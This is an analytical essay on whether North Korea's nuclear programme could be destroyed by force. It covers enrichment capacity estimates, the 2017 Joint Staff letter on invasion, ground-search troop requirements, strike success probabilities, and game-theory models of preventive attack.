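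### How much uranium the plants could make

Lewis and Lair published estimates for each hall in June 2025, when the second Yongbyon plant was still under construction. They gave three figures for that plant, each assuming a different number of cascades. The table uses their figure for 28 cascades, the number the IAEA later gave. VERTIC made its estimate a year later, with the help of the June 2026 photographs. Open Nuclear Network's *Jaewoo Shin for VERTIC* summarises that estimate.

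| Plant | Lewis and Lair: kg of highly enriched uranium a year | VERTIC: kg a year |
|---|---|---|
| Kangson, main hall | 73 | |
| Kangson, annex | 37 | |
| Older Yongbyon plant, first hall | 37 | |
| Older Yongbyon plant, second hall | 49 | |
| Older Yongbyon plant, 2022 annex | 37 | |
| All of the above | 232 | 215 |
| Second Yongbyon plant | 85 | 160 |
| Total | 317 | 375 |

The two estimates are close for the older halls but differ by almost a factor of two for the new plant. Nearly all of that gap comes from the number of centrifuges, since the output per centrifuge is almost the same in both. Lewis and Lair assume 4,592 centrifuges in 28 cascades, while VERTIC assumes twice as many, 9,184, in the same cascades. An expert cited in 38 North's *North Korea’s Expanding Production of Uranium and Conventional Missiles* (2026) also counted about 4,600 centrifuges from the 2026 photographs.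 A second expert thought those cascades could make 100 to 200 kilograms a year, which would require better centrifuges than Lewis and Lair assumed, or uranium enriched to less than weapons grade.

Under the IAEA's rule of thumb of 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium per weapon, the two totals would supply about 13 or 15 weapons a year. Both totals assume that every cascade runs at full capacity and makes bomb material. Some cascades may be making fuel for the light-water reactor, which Grossi said had been operating since April 2026. VERTIC noted in 2025 that the cascades visible in the earlier photographs looked like designs for low-enriched uranium, although North Korea could enrich their output further by running it through them again, or could have other cascades that it has not shown.

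South Korean officials have been less specific about uranium. Chung said in September 2025 that North Korea was operating four enrichment facilities every day, according to PBS. It is unclear whether he counted Yongbyon as one facility or several. The figure he gave in March 2026 was for plutonium, about 100 kilograms over 30 years, including 16 kilograms in the previous year.

The totals also leave out the extension built onto the older Yongbyon plant in September and October 2026. If it holds as many centrifuges as the 2022 annex, it would add about 37 kilograms a year.

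The effect of another plant, at Kusong or elsewhere, would depend on its size. A development plant with a single cascade of 164 machines, the number Lewis and Lair assume, would add only about 3 kilograms a year. A copy of Kangson's main hall would add 73 kilograms, roughly a fifth of the current total. A copy of the second Yongbyon plant would raise the total by 27 per cent using Lewis and Lair's figures and 43 per cent using VERTIC's, or three to six more weapons a year.

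The effect on the stockpile could be larger, because an old plant would have been adding to it for years. A hall like Kangson's that had run unnoticed for a decade would have made about 730 kilograms, enough for 29 weapons. That is 28 to 41 per cent of the stock VERTIC estimated for the end of 2025. The material could also have been moved elsewhere, so an attacker who destroyed the plant could still miss everything it had produced.

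## The Joint Chiefs' 2017 assessment and the standard of complete certainty

In autumn 2017, after North Korea's sixth nuclear test and its first tests of intercontinental missiles, President Donald Trump was threatening to "totally destroy" the country. Ted Lieu and Ruben Gallego, Democratic members of Congress and military veterans, wrote to the defence secretary, James Mattis, to ask what a war would involve. The reply became the best-known official statement on what it would take to disarm North Korea by force.

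### The letter

Lieu and Gallego wrote to Mattis on 26 September and gave him 30 days to answer. They asked for expected casualties, how the United States would prevent "devastating North Korean retaliation" and how it planned to handle the humanitarian disaster that would follow, according to *Reps. Lieu and Gallego Send Letter Asking Mattis to Provide Casualty Estimates* (2017), a press release from Lieu's office. Rear Admiral Michael Dumont's reply was dated 27 October, according to Asia Times, and the lawmakers released it on 4 November. Dumont was vice director of the Joint Staff, which works for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the president's senior military advisers.

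According to The Japan Times, Dumont wrote that only a ground invasion could "locate and destroy — with complete certainty — all components of North Korea's nuclear weapons programs". He gave no casualty figures, which the NZ Herald reported would depend on the intensity and length of a North Korean attack, how much warning civilians had to reach shelters, and how well American and South Korean forces could hit back. He supported the policy of economic and diplomatic pressure and was not recommending an invasion. He also said the military had seen no change in the offensive posture of North Korea's forces.

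Dumont left several subjects for a classified setting, including whether North Korea would use chemical weapons, how the United States would counter a North Korean nuclear response, and the US ability to eliminate nuclear weapons in "deeply buried, underground facilities". BBC's *Joint Chiefs say invasion 'only way' to totally disarm N Korea* presented the two nuclear subjects as a warning that North Korea might launch a nuclear counter-attack while American forces were disabling the tunnels. In the passage The Japan Times quotes, Dumont only names these subjects and makes no prediction. The public letter therefore omits how much air strikes could destroy, which is the information a reader would most need to compare them with an invasion.

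### Whose words were "complete certainty"?

Dumont put the phrase from "locate" to "programs" in quotation marks. He seems to have done the same with "best- or worst-case casualty scenarios", which has nested quotation marks in The Hill's *Pentagon offers assessment of what conflict with NK would look like*, and with "contain escalation", which has them in the NZ Herald. Officials answering a list of questions often quote the questions, so the lawmakers very probably chose the standard of complete certainty themselves, although the published extracts from their letter do not include the phrase.

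Three weeks before the reply, Lieu had already said that a "massive ground invasion" would be needed to be sure of finding and destroying all the weapons, according to Newsweek's *War with North Korea Would Be 'Unbelievably Bloody'* (2017). If his letter asked what would achieve this with complete certainty, Dumont could hardly have answered "air strikes". In that case, Dumont's reply shows that the Joint Staff did not think bombing could meet Lieu's extremely demanding standard, but not whether it thought a president should insist on that standard.

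*Pentagon says ground troops would be needed to destroy weapons stockpiles amassed* (Talmazan, 2017) printed the phrase without the inner quotation marks, as the Pentagon's own blunt assessment. The lawmakers left out the standard of complete certainty. On the day they released the letter, 16 members of Congress who were veterans, all but one of them Democrats, said the Joint Chiefs had confirmed that an invasion was "the only way to destroy North Korea's nuclear arsenal". Their statement, *Rep Lieu Leads 16 Veteran Member Statement on Dangers of Ground Invasion* (2017), from Lieu's office, also claims that the Joint Chiefs saw no reason to believe North Korea would hold back its chemical and biological weapons, though Dumont had called the use of chemical weapons "an open question".

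Lieu and Gallego wrote in a later article, reprinted in World Beyond War's *It Is Not Time to Bomb North Korea*, that the Defense Department had told them an invasion would be necessary to destroy Kim Jong Un's "nuclear sites". Read literally, this is false, because aircraft can destroy a building like the enrichment hall at Kangson without ground troops. The same article says the Congressional Research Service had estimated 300,000 deaths in the first few days of fighting, but that was the top of a range that began at 30,000. The lawmakers had good reasons to fear a war, but each retelling made the official evidence sound firmer than it was.

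### What the sentence claims

Dumont wrote that only an invasion could give complete certainty about every part of the programme. His sentence leaves open whether an invasion would be enough, and whether air strikes could destroy nearly all of the programme.

The published parts of the letter don't explain why bombing would not be enough. Lieu told Newsweek that the problem was limited intelligence, which made it hard to pinpoint the weapons. Dumont's mention of deeply buried facilities suggests that bombs also might not reach some weapons even at known locations. Bigger bombs could help reach buried weapons, but they would not help with sites that intelligence had missed.

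The third difficulty is that even if the bombs hit everything, the attacker could not confirm from the air what they had destroyed. Suppose aircraft collapse the entrances to a tunnel that held six warheads the week before. The attacker cannot tell from above whether the warheads are crushed, intact behind the rubble or somewhere else. An air campaign could in principle destroy the whole programme by luck, but the attacker could not be certain of that without sending people in to look.

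Inspectors can also enter a site with North Korea's permission. At Kumchang-ri, 14 Americans with measuring equipment did so and answered the main question about that site. Dumont's statement that a ground invasion is the "only" way therefore makes sense if he was comparing ways of using force.

The words "all components" also widen the task well beyond warheads, since they could cover centrifuges, stocks of uranium and plutonium, machine tools and perhaps design documents. An attacker who wanted only to stop North Korea from firing a nuclear missile at an American city would have a much shorter list of targets. The Congressional Research Service's *The North Korean Nuclear Challenge*, which the lawmakers cited on casualties, lists such aims separately among its seven military options, which include destroying intercontinental missile facilities and launch pads, destroying nuclear facilities,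 and overthrowing the government.

### What General Selva meant by "most"

Three months after Dumont's letter, General Paul Selva, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told reporters that American forces could "get at most of" Kim's missile infrastructure. The Day's *U.S. can destroy 'most' of North Korea's nuclear missile infrastructure* reports that Selva had a favourable scenario in mind and declined to give a percentage of missiles.

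This sounds more optimistic than Dumont's letter but does not contradict it. Selva pointed out that infrastructure is "not just the missiles", giving the example of a sergeant who cannot launch a missile because the Americans have blown up his barracks. Barracks do not move and are visible in satellite images. A strike could therefore destroy most of the infrastructure but leave many launchers intact, though those launchers might have fewer crews, less fuel and worse communications.

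Selva was much less confident about finding the missiles. He said in the same meeting that North Korea designs all its missile facilities to hide their existence, according to Aerospace America's *North Korea is good at hiding nuclear missiles, limiting warning time*. He said the United States was "as diligent as we can possibly be" in cataloguing them, but he thought the country was unlikely to get any warning before a launch. Aerospace America takes his "dozen minutes or so" to mean the time left to intercept a missile after launch, rather than warning beforehand. Either way, there would be almost no time to start looking for the other launchers.

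"Most" must also mean most of the sites the United States had catalogued. Selva could judge what share of the known sites his forces could hit, but he could not count the sites missing from the list. He said the United States did not practise pre-emption "as a matter of course", though he did not rule out a first strike if North Korea showed hostile intent.

### How many troops a search would need

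The RAND Corporation's *Closing the Strategy-Policy Gap in Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Bonds, Larson and colleagues, 2014) gives the best public estimate of the size of a ground search: 188,000 American ground troops. They would seize, secure, search and clear the key sites, and protect the supply routes. The figure could fall to 73,000 if the remnants of the North Korean army posed little risk, or rise to 273,000 if the risk were high.

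All three figures are for operations after the North Korean state has collapsed. They exclude the troops needed for large-scale combat against an intact army, humanitarian aid and keeping order. In the invasion Dumont described, American and South Korean forces would first have to defeat the North Korean army, so their total number would need to be considerably larger.

Most of the variation comes from how hard the defenders fight. RAND expected the US Army to have 33 active combat brigades in 2017, with 11 available at any time under normal rotation. In the most hostile conditions, all 33 brigades could handle 23 large sites at once, or nearly one and a half brigades per site. In the least hostile conditions that RAND compared, the 11 available brigades could handle 34 sites, or about a third of a brigade per site.

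RAND's list of 141 sites appears by category in the Asan Institute study by Kim and Ham.

| Type of site | Sites listed | Critical sites |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 39 | 9 |
| Chemical | 38 | 15 |
| Biological | 15 | 10 |
| Missile | 49 | 12 |
| Total | 141 | 46 |

The table counts the whole Yongbyon complex as one site. Kim and Ham also count its 19 facilities separately, which gives 159 sites, 64 of them critical. Not all the critical sites are large, but if they were, the Army could tackle only half of them at once in the worst conditions. A search would probably have to go in stages, and the defenders could empty the later sites in the meantime.

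The nuclear part of the list illustrates how incomplete target knowledge was. More than half of its entries are uranium mines, deposits and mills, and two are reactors that North Korea never finished. The nine critical sites include Kumchang-ri, listed as a suspected nuclear store 15 years after American inspectors found the tunnel there empty. They also include five suspected enrichment plants outside Yongbyon, at Taechon, Pakchon, Ch'onma-san, Hagap and Yongjo-ri, none of which the IAEA now names as an enrichment site. The list omits the working enrichment plant at Kangson.

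A real invasion force would have better information than RAND, which took its list of sites from a public database. American intelligence had reportedly connected Kangson with the nuclear programme by 2010. But the estimate of 188,000 troops rests on a list that was wrong in both directions, so it is only a rough indication of scale. Adding one building like Kangson would change the estimate little, but adding several hundred suspect tunnels could change it a lot.

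Specialists would be even scarcer than soldiers. 38 North's *The WMD Challenges Posed by a Collapse of North Korea* says the US Army had two nuclear disablement teams of 11 people each. Ordinary troops would have to surround each site, with up to 600 needed for a small one and far more for Yongbyon. The specialists would then detain anyone inside, survey the equipment and collect documents, possibly in protective suits. They would need translators who knew Korean terms for weapons production. Reaching a site could take hours or weeks, and one important find could tie up a team that other sites needed.

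Two teams, each inspecting one site a week, would take almost five months to visit RAND's 39 nuclear sites. If each team inspected one tunnel a day, they would need more than four years for the 3,206 random visits in Kim and Ham's calculation. In practice, ordinary soldiers would have to do most of the first searches, and they would be worse than the teams at recognising what they found.

### Finding one hidden store and finding them all

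Those 3,206 visits give inspectors a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of ten stores hidden among 14,000 tunnels. The chance of finding any particular store is only 20.6 per cent, which is the share of tunnels visited multiplied by the 90 per cent chance that inspectors recognise a store when they visit it.

An invader trying to meet Dumont's standard has to find all ten. The chance of that is 0.206 to the tenth power, or about one in seven million. The same search would almost certainly show that North Korea had cheated, but it would almost certainly fail to disarm the country. The table extends the calculation on the same assumptions.

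| Tunnels searched | Chance of finding at least one store | Average number found | Chance of finding all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,206 | 90% | 2.1 | 1 in 7 million |
| 7,000 | 99.7% | 4.5 | 0.03% |
| 12,600 | Almost 100% | 8.1 | 12% |
| 14,000 | Almost 100% | 9 | 35% |
| 14,000, twice | Almost 100% | 9.9 | 90% |

The last row is too optimistic because it assumes that a second team has an independent 90 per cent chance of spotting whatever the first team missed. In practice, the second team will probably miss the same false walls as the first. To be 99 per cent sure of finding all ten stores in a single pass, searchers would need to recognise each one 99.9 per cent of the time.

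Having more stores also makes it easier for inspectors to find one, but harder for a complete search to find them all. With five stores among 14,000 tunnels, inspectors need 5,735 visits for a 90 per cent chance of finding one, and with 20 they need only 1,692. A state that wants to deceive inspectors should therefore use few hiding places. But a single complete search would find all of five stores 59 per cent of the time and all of 20 only 12 per cent of the time, so a state that expects an invasion should spread its weapons out. Kim and Ham describe this trade-off and doubt that North Korea would put all its warheads in one place. Spreading them out would also let more people know the secret and create more journeys for satellites to spot.

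If intelligence agencies could narrow the search to 500 tunnels that included all ten stores, inspectors would need only about 114 random visits for a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one, instead of 3,206. Searching all 500 would still find all ten only 35 per cent of the time, because searchers can miss a store even when they are in the right tunnel. If two of the ten stores were outside the shortlist, even perfect searchers would find no more than eight.

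Leads found during the search could matter more than the original shortlist. A guard at one store may know where a convoy went next, and a logbook may list deliveries to five others. This is the main reason the random model is too pessimistic about an occupation. 38 North's article describes each site partly as a place to learn about other sites, which makes documents and detained staff important.

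Occupying troops could also open places that North Korea would refuse to show inspectors. Kim and Ham cite Thae Yong-ho, a former North Korean deputy ambassador in London, who expected the country never to open its political prison camps. Their model leaves out any place inspectors cannot enter and any site they do not know about. An invasion would remove the barrier to entry, but troops still would not know where every site was. Kim and Ham thought that literal completeness would mean searching the entire country "with a fine-tooth comb", and that it would be virtually impossible to rule out hidden warheads.

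The model also assumes that the stores stay where they are. Defenders with a few trucks could move warheads into a tunnel that troops had already cleared, unless the troops left guards behind. Guarding every cleared tunnel would quickly use up the available troops.

### Iraq as a test

The United States has searched an occupied country for weapons of mass destruction once, in Iraq after the invasion of March 2003. RAND's *Pentagon Should Elevate the Importance of Eliminating Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2014) says the initial air campaign of the 1991 Gulf War left untouched thousands of munitions and thousands of tonnes of chemical agents and their ingredients. This supports Dumont's view that an attacker who wants to eliminate all of a country's weapons of mass destruction has to send people in.

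RAND describes the first efforts to seize and search suspected sites in Iraq in 2003 as hastily conceived and significantly under-resourced. The Iraq Survey Group took over that June and worked until early 2005, with about 1,400 people, most of them American, and an occupying army to protect them. The group could interview scientists, read captured documents and visit almost any building, but the country was still too big to search thoroughly. David Kay, the group's first leader, told Congress in October 2003 that it had not yet examined about 120 of Iraq's 130 or so known ammunition depots.

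In June 2003 the Iraqi scientist Mahdi Obeidi handed over centrifuge parts and documents that he had buried in his Baghdad garden 12 years earlier. United Nations inspectors had worked in Iraq for much of the 1990s without finding them. The few parts he had buried could not enrich uranium, but they were "components" in the sense of Dumont's letter. No plausible number of troops would have dug up every garden in Baghdad to find them.

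Under its second leader, Charles Duelfer, the group concluded that Iraq had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Those conclusions have held up. The group also judged an official transfer of weapons material to Syria before the war unlikely, but could not rule out that limited amounts had been moved unofficially. American troops found roughly 5,000 old chemical munitions between 2004 and 2011, mostly from before 1991, the New York Times reported in 2014. Many were rusted or leaking, and some injured soldiers, but they did not amount to the active programme that the United States had gone to war over.

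An occupation can settle whether a country has a large weapons programme without accounting for every item, and for Iraq that was the main question. In North Korea, however, a search might miss finished nuclear warheads, and a single one could destroy much of a city.

The comparison with Iraq is imperfect because the Iraq Survey Group was mostly trying to confirm that weapons were absent. In North Korea, searchers would know that the weapons existed, and many more people would have worked with them and could say where they were. But North Korea has far more tunnels, and its forces might use the weapons during the search or smuggle them across a border.

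Searchers in North Korea would also have trouble knowing when they had finished. VERTIC's upper estimate of the highly enriched uranium produced by the end of 2025 ranges from 1.8 to 2.6 tonnes, a difference large enough for about 32 weapons. If troops recovered 1.8 tonnes, they could not tell from this estimate whether they had everything. They would need North Korea's production records, the engineers who kept them, and measurements of the equipment to check both. Bombing the plants first could destroy much of that evidence.

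## What an incomplete target list does to the case for a strike

A government that rules out an invasion may still consider bombing. The main argument against relying on a strike has three premises.

1. The purpose of the strike is to remove North Korea's ability to make and use nuclear weapons.
2. That ability survives if certain parts of the programme survive.
3. The attacker cannot show that its target list contains all those parts.

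If all three premises are true, the attacker cannot rely on the strike to achieve its purpose. The strike might still work by luck, so a supporter can either dispute a premise or argue that an unreliable strike is worth the risk.

### Is delay enough?

An attacker may not need to remove the programme for good. The Congressional Research Service cites experts who thought American strikes on nuclear facilities would "at best" set the programme back by several years. That delay could be worth having, since governments change and sanctions would have more time to work. The attacker could also strike again. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, describes a preventive attack as the first step in a long campaign that would also use covert action and economic pressure.

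Each new round of strikes needs a new target list, because after the first strike the defender knows which sites the attacker had found and can rebuild elsewhere. The political scientists Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe note in *Arms Diffusion and War* (2012) that a limited attack would presumably be less destructive than a full war but might have to be repeated. Attackers struck the Iranian sites at Natanz and Isfahan again less than a year after the strikes of June 2025, according to FDD's *Strikes on Iranian Nuclear Sites Signal Resolve To End Tehran’s Nuclear Weapons* (2026).

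Delay is also worth less against a country that already has nuclear weapons. By VERTIC's upper estimates, North Korea had already made enough highly enriched uranium for 72 to 104 weapons by the end of 2025. Destroying every centrifuge would not eliminate that uranium.

### Can the hidden parts work without the known ones?

An attacker may not have to find a hidden plant if it can bomb another plant that the hidden one depends on. In *Osirak Redux?*, Raas and Long (2006) asked whether Israel could destroy Iran's nuclear programme and accepted that it could not hit every site. They chose three "critical nodes": the uranium conversion plant at Isfahan, the enrichment plant at Natanz, and the heavy-water plant and unfinished reactors at Arak. They reasoned that destroying the means of producing nuclear material would cause the longest setback, because that material is the hardest part of a bomb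 to obtain. They left out the power reactor at Bushehr because its plutonium would make poor bombs and Russia was to take back the spent fuel.

The same reasoning could apply to North Korea. A hidden centrifuge hall needs uranium hexafluoride. If one known plant made all of it, bombing that plant would eventually stop enrichment at every hall in the country, including those nobody had found.

The Cipher Brief, a security news site, argues that Iran spread its fuel cycle over several cities so that losing one site would leave the others intact. This gives only partial protection, because if conversion happens in one city and enrichment in another, losing either breaks the chain. A programme is safer if it has two plants for the same step, or a large enough stock of the material that passes between steps. To be confident of stopping North Korea's hidden enrichment halls, an attacker would have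 to know that there was no second conversion plant and no large store of gas cylinders. That list is shorter than one covering every hall, but it would still have to be complete. Even if the plants stopped, North Korea could still use its finished warheads.

### Could the list be nearly complete already?

The strategist Edward Luttwak disputed the claim that a strike would take thousands of sorties. In an article quoted by the blog The Fulda Gap (2018), he wrote that North Korea's known, probable and possible nuclear facilities almost certainly number fewer than three dozen, most of them quite small. He may well have been right about the number of sorties.

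Lewis (2018), in *A Modest Proposal for Striking North Korea*, replied that the difficulty is knowing precisely what to bomb, and that Luttwak had said little about it. RAND's 2014 list of nuclear sites was about as long as Luttwak's, yet it left out Kangson. Including "possible" sites only adds places that somebody already suspects. Luttwak's figure also covers nuclear facilities but not missile launchers. According to The Fulda Gap, the United States would have to hit the launchers simultaneously, because striking them one after another would alert the remaining crews.

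### The chance of destroying everything

Suppose North Korea keeps one weapon at each of *n* sites. The attacker finds each site with probability *d* and destroys a site it has found with probability *k*. The chance of destroying any one site is *dk*, and if the outcomes at different sites are independent, the chance of destroying them all is (*dk*)ⁿ. The average number of surviving weapons is *n*(1 − *dk*).

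If an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding each of ten sites and a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one it finds, it has an 85.5 per cent chance of destroying any given site. Its chance of destroying all ten is only about 21 per cent.

| Case, with ten sites | *d* | *k* | Chance of destroying all | Average survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.9 | 0.95 | 21% | 1.45 |
| Two independent attacks on each site found | 0.9 | 0.9975 | 34% | 1.02 |
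| Perfect weapons | 0.9 | 1 | 35% | 1 |
| Perfect knowledge | 1 | 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| Two attacks and near-perfect knowledge | 0.99 | 0.9975 | 88% | 0.12 |

The attacker can improve *k* by sending more bombs, but attacking each site more than twice adds almost nothing. To do better than 35 per cent, it has to find more sites. In the published version of their study, Raas and Long (2007) concluded that precision weapons had made intelligence on the location of nuclear sites "the primary limiting factor" in strikes of this kind.

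It is also much harder to measure *d* than *k*, because nobody outside North Korea knows the total number of sites. The 90 per cent in the table is only an illustration, and a planner who used it for a real strike would be guessing.

More sites make complete success much less likely. With 50 sites and the starting values, the chance of destroying all of them is about one in 2,500. With 200 mobile launchers and the same values, an average of 29 would survive.

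### What happens if the sites are not independent

The formula assumes that finding one site does not affect the chance of finding the next. That assumption is probably wrong, because North Korea may use the same method to hide several sites, and one informant may know about all of them.

In an extreme case, all ten sites rely on one deception. The attacker has a 90 per cent chance of seeing through it and finding everything, and a 10 per cent chance of finding nothing. On average, it still finds nine sites and 1.45 survive. But the chance of destroying all ten rises from 21 to 54 per cent, while the chance that all ten survive rises from about one in 240 million to one in ten. A government that looked only at the average would miss both changes.

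A good source can have a similar effect. Suppose the attacker has a 50 per cent chance of recruiting an official with the full list, and otherwise finds each site 80 per cent of the time. The average *d* is still 90 per cent, but the chance of destroying everything is now 33 per cent. If the official is a double agent, however, the attacker would bomb ten decoys.

Uneven knowledge lowers the odds of destroying every site. If the attacker is certain of eight sites and has a 50 per cent chance of finding each of the other two, its average chance of finding a site is again 90 per cent, but it destroys all ten only 15 per cent of the time. If it is certain of nine and doesn't know the tenth exists, it has no chance of destroying all ten. This last case may be closer to the real situation in North Korea.

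### When fewer surviving weapons are worth having

Someone who accepts all three premises can still favour a strike to limit damage. If North Korea were about to fire ten nuclear missiles, its enemies would much rather face the one or two that survived a strike than all ten.

Suppose North Korea would fire every weapon that survived a strike, and that without a strike it would fire all ten with probability *p*. In the starting case, it would fire an average of 1.45 weapons after a strike, compared with 10*p* without one. The strike therefore reduces the expected number only if *p* is above 14.5 per cent. This threshold is 1 − *dk* regardless of the number of weapons. If North Korea would retaliate only half the time, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent.

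The Congressional Research Service distinguishes a pre-emptive attack, against an enemy who is about to strike, from a preventive attack, against a less immediate threat. The argument that a strike would limit damage is much stronger for pre-emption, because *p* is high when an enemy is about to strike. In an ordinary year most people would put *p* well below 14.5 per cent, and at that level a preventive strike would raise the expected number of nuclear weapons fired.

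The crisis that raises *p* also lowers *d*, because the launchers would probably leave their bases. If that reduced the chance of finding each weapon to 50 per cent, the threshold would rise to 52.5 per cent, so the attacker would need to think war more likely than not. The calculation also leaves out North Korea's artillery, which could cause tens of thousands of casualties in South Korea within hours.

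### Three aims and the knowledge each requires

| Aim | What the attacker has to know | What one missed site does |
|---|---|---|
| Delay production | The location and function of the plants that production depends on | Shortens the delay, if it can work without the destroyed plants |
| Destroy all deliverable weapons | The position of every weapon at the moment of attack, and that there are no others | Leaves a weapon that North Korea can fire |
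| Coerce the government | One target that the government values, and how it would react to losing it | May matter little, unless the site holds weapons for retaliation |

A strike meant to delay production can achieve much of its aim even if the target list is incomplete. Suppose North Korea has a hidden copy of Kangson's main hall. On Lewis and Lair's figures, destroying only the known enrichment plants would still cut total capacity by 81 per cent. North Korea would then need about four months to make enough enriched uranium for another weapon, instead of a little over three weeks.

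The United States could try to delay the missile programme without a list of hidden sites by shooting down test missiles from ships, an option the Congressional Research Service discusses. Without enough tests, North Korea could not be sure that its long-range missiles worked. But the ships' interceptors were not designed to hit intercontinental missiles, a failed interception would make American defences look weaker, and North Korea would keep its existing weapons.

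Destroying all of North Korea's deliverable weapons would require much better knowledge. The Congressional Research Service notes that there seems to be little information about the number, types and locations of the country's nuclear devices and warheads. Even an accurate list of storage tunnels would not be enough if trucks had moved the warheads the night before the strike.

Coercion requires the shortest target list. An attacker could bomb one well-known missile plant and threaten to bomb more unless North Korea negotiated. The hard part is predicting Kim Jong Un's reaction, which satellite images cannot show. The Cato Institute, another American think tank, warns that Kim could mistake even a limited attack for the start of an attempt to overthrow him. He might then use his weapons before he lost them. Missed sites also weaken the threat of further strikes, because Kim can see which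 of his hidden sites the attacker has not found.

### Why the attacker may not know whether it succeeded

After a strike, the attacker can photograph the targets and hit any that are still standing again. In the starting case, this could raise the chance that nothing survives from 21 per cent to 35 per cent, the same as if every weapon destroyed its target. More photographs of those targets cannot raise it further, because the remaining doubt is about sites that were never on the list.

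The attacker also cannot see what was inside a collapsed tunnel, and silence from North Korea is only weak evidence that the strike succeeded. Suppose a month passes without retaliation or any sign of surviving weapons. If this would happen 80 per cent of the time even when some weapons had survived, the chance of complete success rises only from 35 to 40 per cent. No single event could prove success in the way that a missile launch would prove failure.

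Governments may also disagree about what counts as success. According to CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement*, American analysts tend to estimate how long Iran would need to build a deliverable weapon, while Israeli analysts estimate the time to a rudimentary device. The same damage can therefore lead to different estimates of the delay. Early leaked assessments of the 2025 strikes described significant damage, but less than the "total obliteration" President Trump had claimed.

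### Attacking without proof

Game theorists have studied how uncertainty affects the decision to attack, using models in which each side also considers how the other will respond.

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in *Known Unknowns* (2014), analysed a strong state facing a weaker one that might be arming in secret. If the strong state can see every military investment, the threat of preventive war deters the weaker state from arming, and there is peace. But the weaker state may try to finish a weapon before being discovered if the strong state can miss an investment, and the strong state, knowing this, may attack without conclusive evidence.

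An example with invented numbers shows why detection matters. Suppose getting a bomb in secret is worth 6 to the weaker state, and being caught and attacked is worth −4. Suppose also that the strong state attacks only when it has proof, which it obtains with probability *s* if the weaker state builds. The weaker state gains from building if 6(1 − *s*) is greater than 4*s*, or *s* is below 60 per cent. If *s* is higher than that, the weaker state does not build, so the strong state does not attack. But when *s* is below 60 per cent, a strong state that waits for proof will often face a finished bomb. If it fears the bomb enough, it will sometimes attack without proof, and some of those attacks will hit states that were not building anything.

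Debs and Monteiro applied their theory to the 2003 invasion of Iraq. William Spaniel, then a doctoral candidate at the University of Rochester, objected that imperfect information could not explain that war, because Saddam Hussein had taken credible steps to reopen negotiations just before the invasion. His objection concerns the Iraqi case more than the general logic, but it raises the question of why a state without a bomb would not prove that it had none.

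### Attacking despite a correct report of no bomb

*Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) models a conflict between a potential attacker and a weaker state. The weaker state can build a bomb, not build one, or not build one and open its facilities to inspectors. Some governments would rather be attacked than open up, perhaps because opening up would make them look weak at home. The attacker does not know which kind of government it faces. Its intelligence service reports either "bomb" or "no bomb", and both sides know how likely the report is to be right.

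Their worked example gives each outcome a value from 0, the worst, to 1, the best.

| Outcome | Value to the weaker state | Value to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb, no attack | 1 | 0 |
| No bomb, no attack | 0.15 | 1 |
| No bomb, attack | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Bomb, attack | 0 | 0.7 |

If the weaker state wants the bomb very badly and the intelligence service is right 80 per cent of the time, a government that refuses inspection builds a bomb 82 per cent of the time. The attacker expects this, so even after a report of "no bomb" it thinks there is a 53 per cent chance of one. Attacking and waiting are then equally good for it, and it attacks after 37.5 per cent of such reports. If it attacked less often, the weaker state would always build. A government that has no bomb therefore has more than a one in three chance of being attacked even when the intelligence is correct.

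Better intelligence changes the outcome sharply. With these values, the article's formula puts the turning point at about 86 per cent accuracy, though the article prints 82. If the service is right 90 per cent of the time, the same formulas give an 11 per cent chance that the weaker state builds a bomb, and the attacker never strikes after a "no bomb" report. The overall chance of an attack falls from 73 to 18 per cent. But even governments that would have accepted inspectors at 80 per cent accuracy now refuse them, because a mistaken attack has become unlikely.

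The attacker's willingness to strike despite a "no bomb" report depends on how much the weaker state wants a bomb. If that state had little to gain from a bomb and much to lose if an attack destroyed it, the attacker would never strike after such a report, even with poor intelligence.

### Waiting for better intelligence

A potential attacker may know that a programme exists but not how far it has got. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), also by Bas and Coe, models a programme with two stages. The potential attacker occasionally learns which stage the programme has reached. It prefers to wait during the first stage, since war is costly and the programme may make no progress, but it attacks as soon as it learns that the second stage has begun. If it learns nothing for long enough, it may attack anyway.

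Suppose that each year a programme in the first stage has a 10 per cent chance of moving to the second, and a programme in the second stage has a 20 per cent chance of producing a bomb. If an observer confirms that a programme is in the first stage and then gets no further news, the formula in Bas and Coe's appendix gives an 8 per cent chance that it is in the second stage after one year, 26 per cent after five years and 36 per cent after ten. That chance never rises above 44 per cent. The model assumes that everyone would know if the state had obtained a bomb, so each year without one is some evidence that the programme is still in the first stage.

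An observer willing to attack at 30 per cent would do so after seven years of silence, perhaps against a programme that had made no progress. One that required 50 per cent would never attack on silence alone, and might hear nothing until the bomb was finished. Something like this happened in the 1940s, when the United States knew the Soviet Union was working on a bomb but expected it to take a long time. Bas and Coe think this partly explains why President Harry Truman did not attack before the Soviet test of 1949.

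Some statistical evidence supports the idea that attackers wait. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* reports that Bas and Coe found preventive attacks in about 6 per cent of cases where observers estimated that a bomb was less than four years away, and in 1.9 per cent of the others. Their data had only 219 cases, so these percentages represent 13 attacks at most. Governments also seriously considered an attack more than 14 times as often when they thought a bomb was near.

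In this model, better monitoring makes the observer more likely to catch a programme at the second stage, which makes a bomb less likely. But the observer also gets more reassuring news from the first stage, and may relax just before the programme advances. Better intelligence can therefore lead to both fewer wars and more countries with nuclear weapons.

### When doubt encourages an attack and when it deters one

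In the model by Jelnov and colleagues, poor intelligence makes an attack more likely, partly because the attacker can always destroy the bomb if there is one. The attacker is unsure only whether the bomb exists, whereas an attacker of North Korea would know that the weapons exist but might not be able to find them all.

Including the chance that a strike misses some weapons reverses the result of their example. Suppose the attacker is certain that the weaker state has the bomb, but a strike has only a 21 per cent chance of destroying everything. Success is still worth 0.7, and waiting is worth 0. If a failed strike is worth less than about −0.19, because the surviving weapons might hit a city, attacking is worse than waiting. Here better intelligence makes an attack more likely, since it raises the chance of success.

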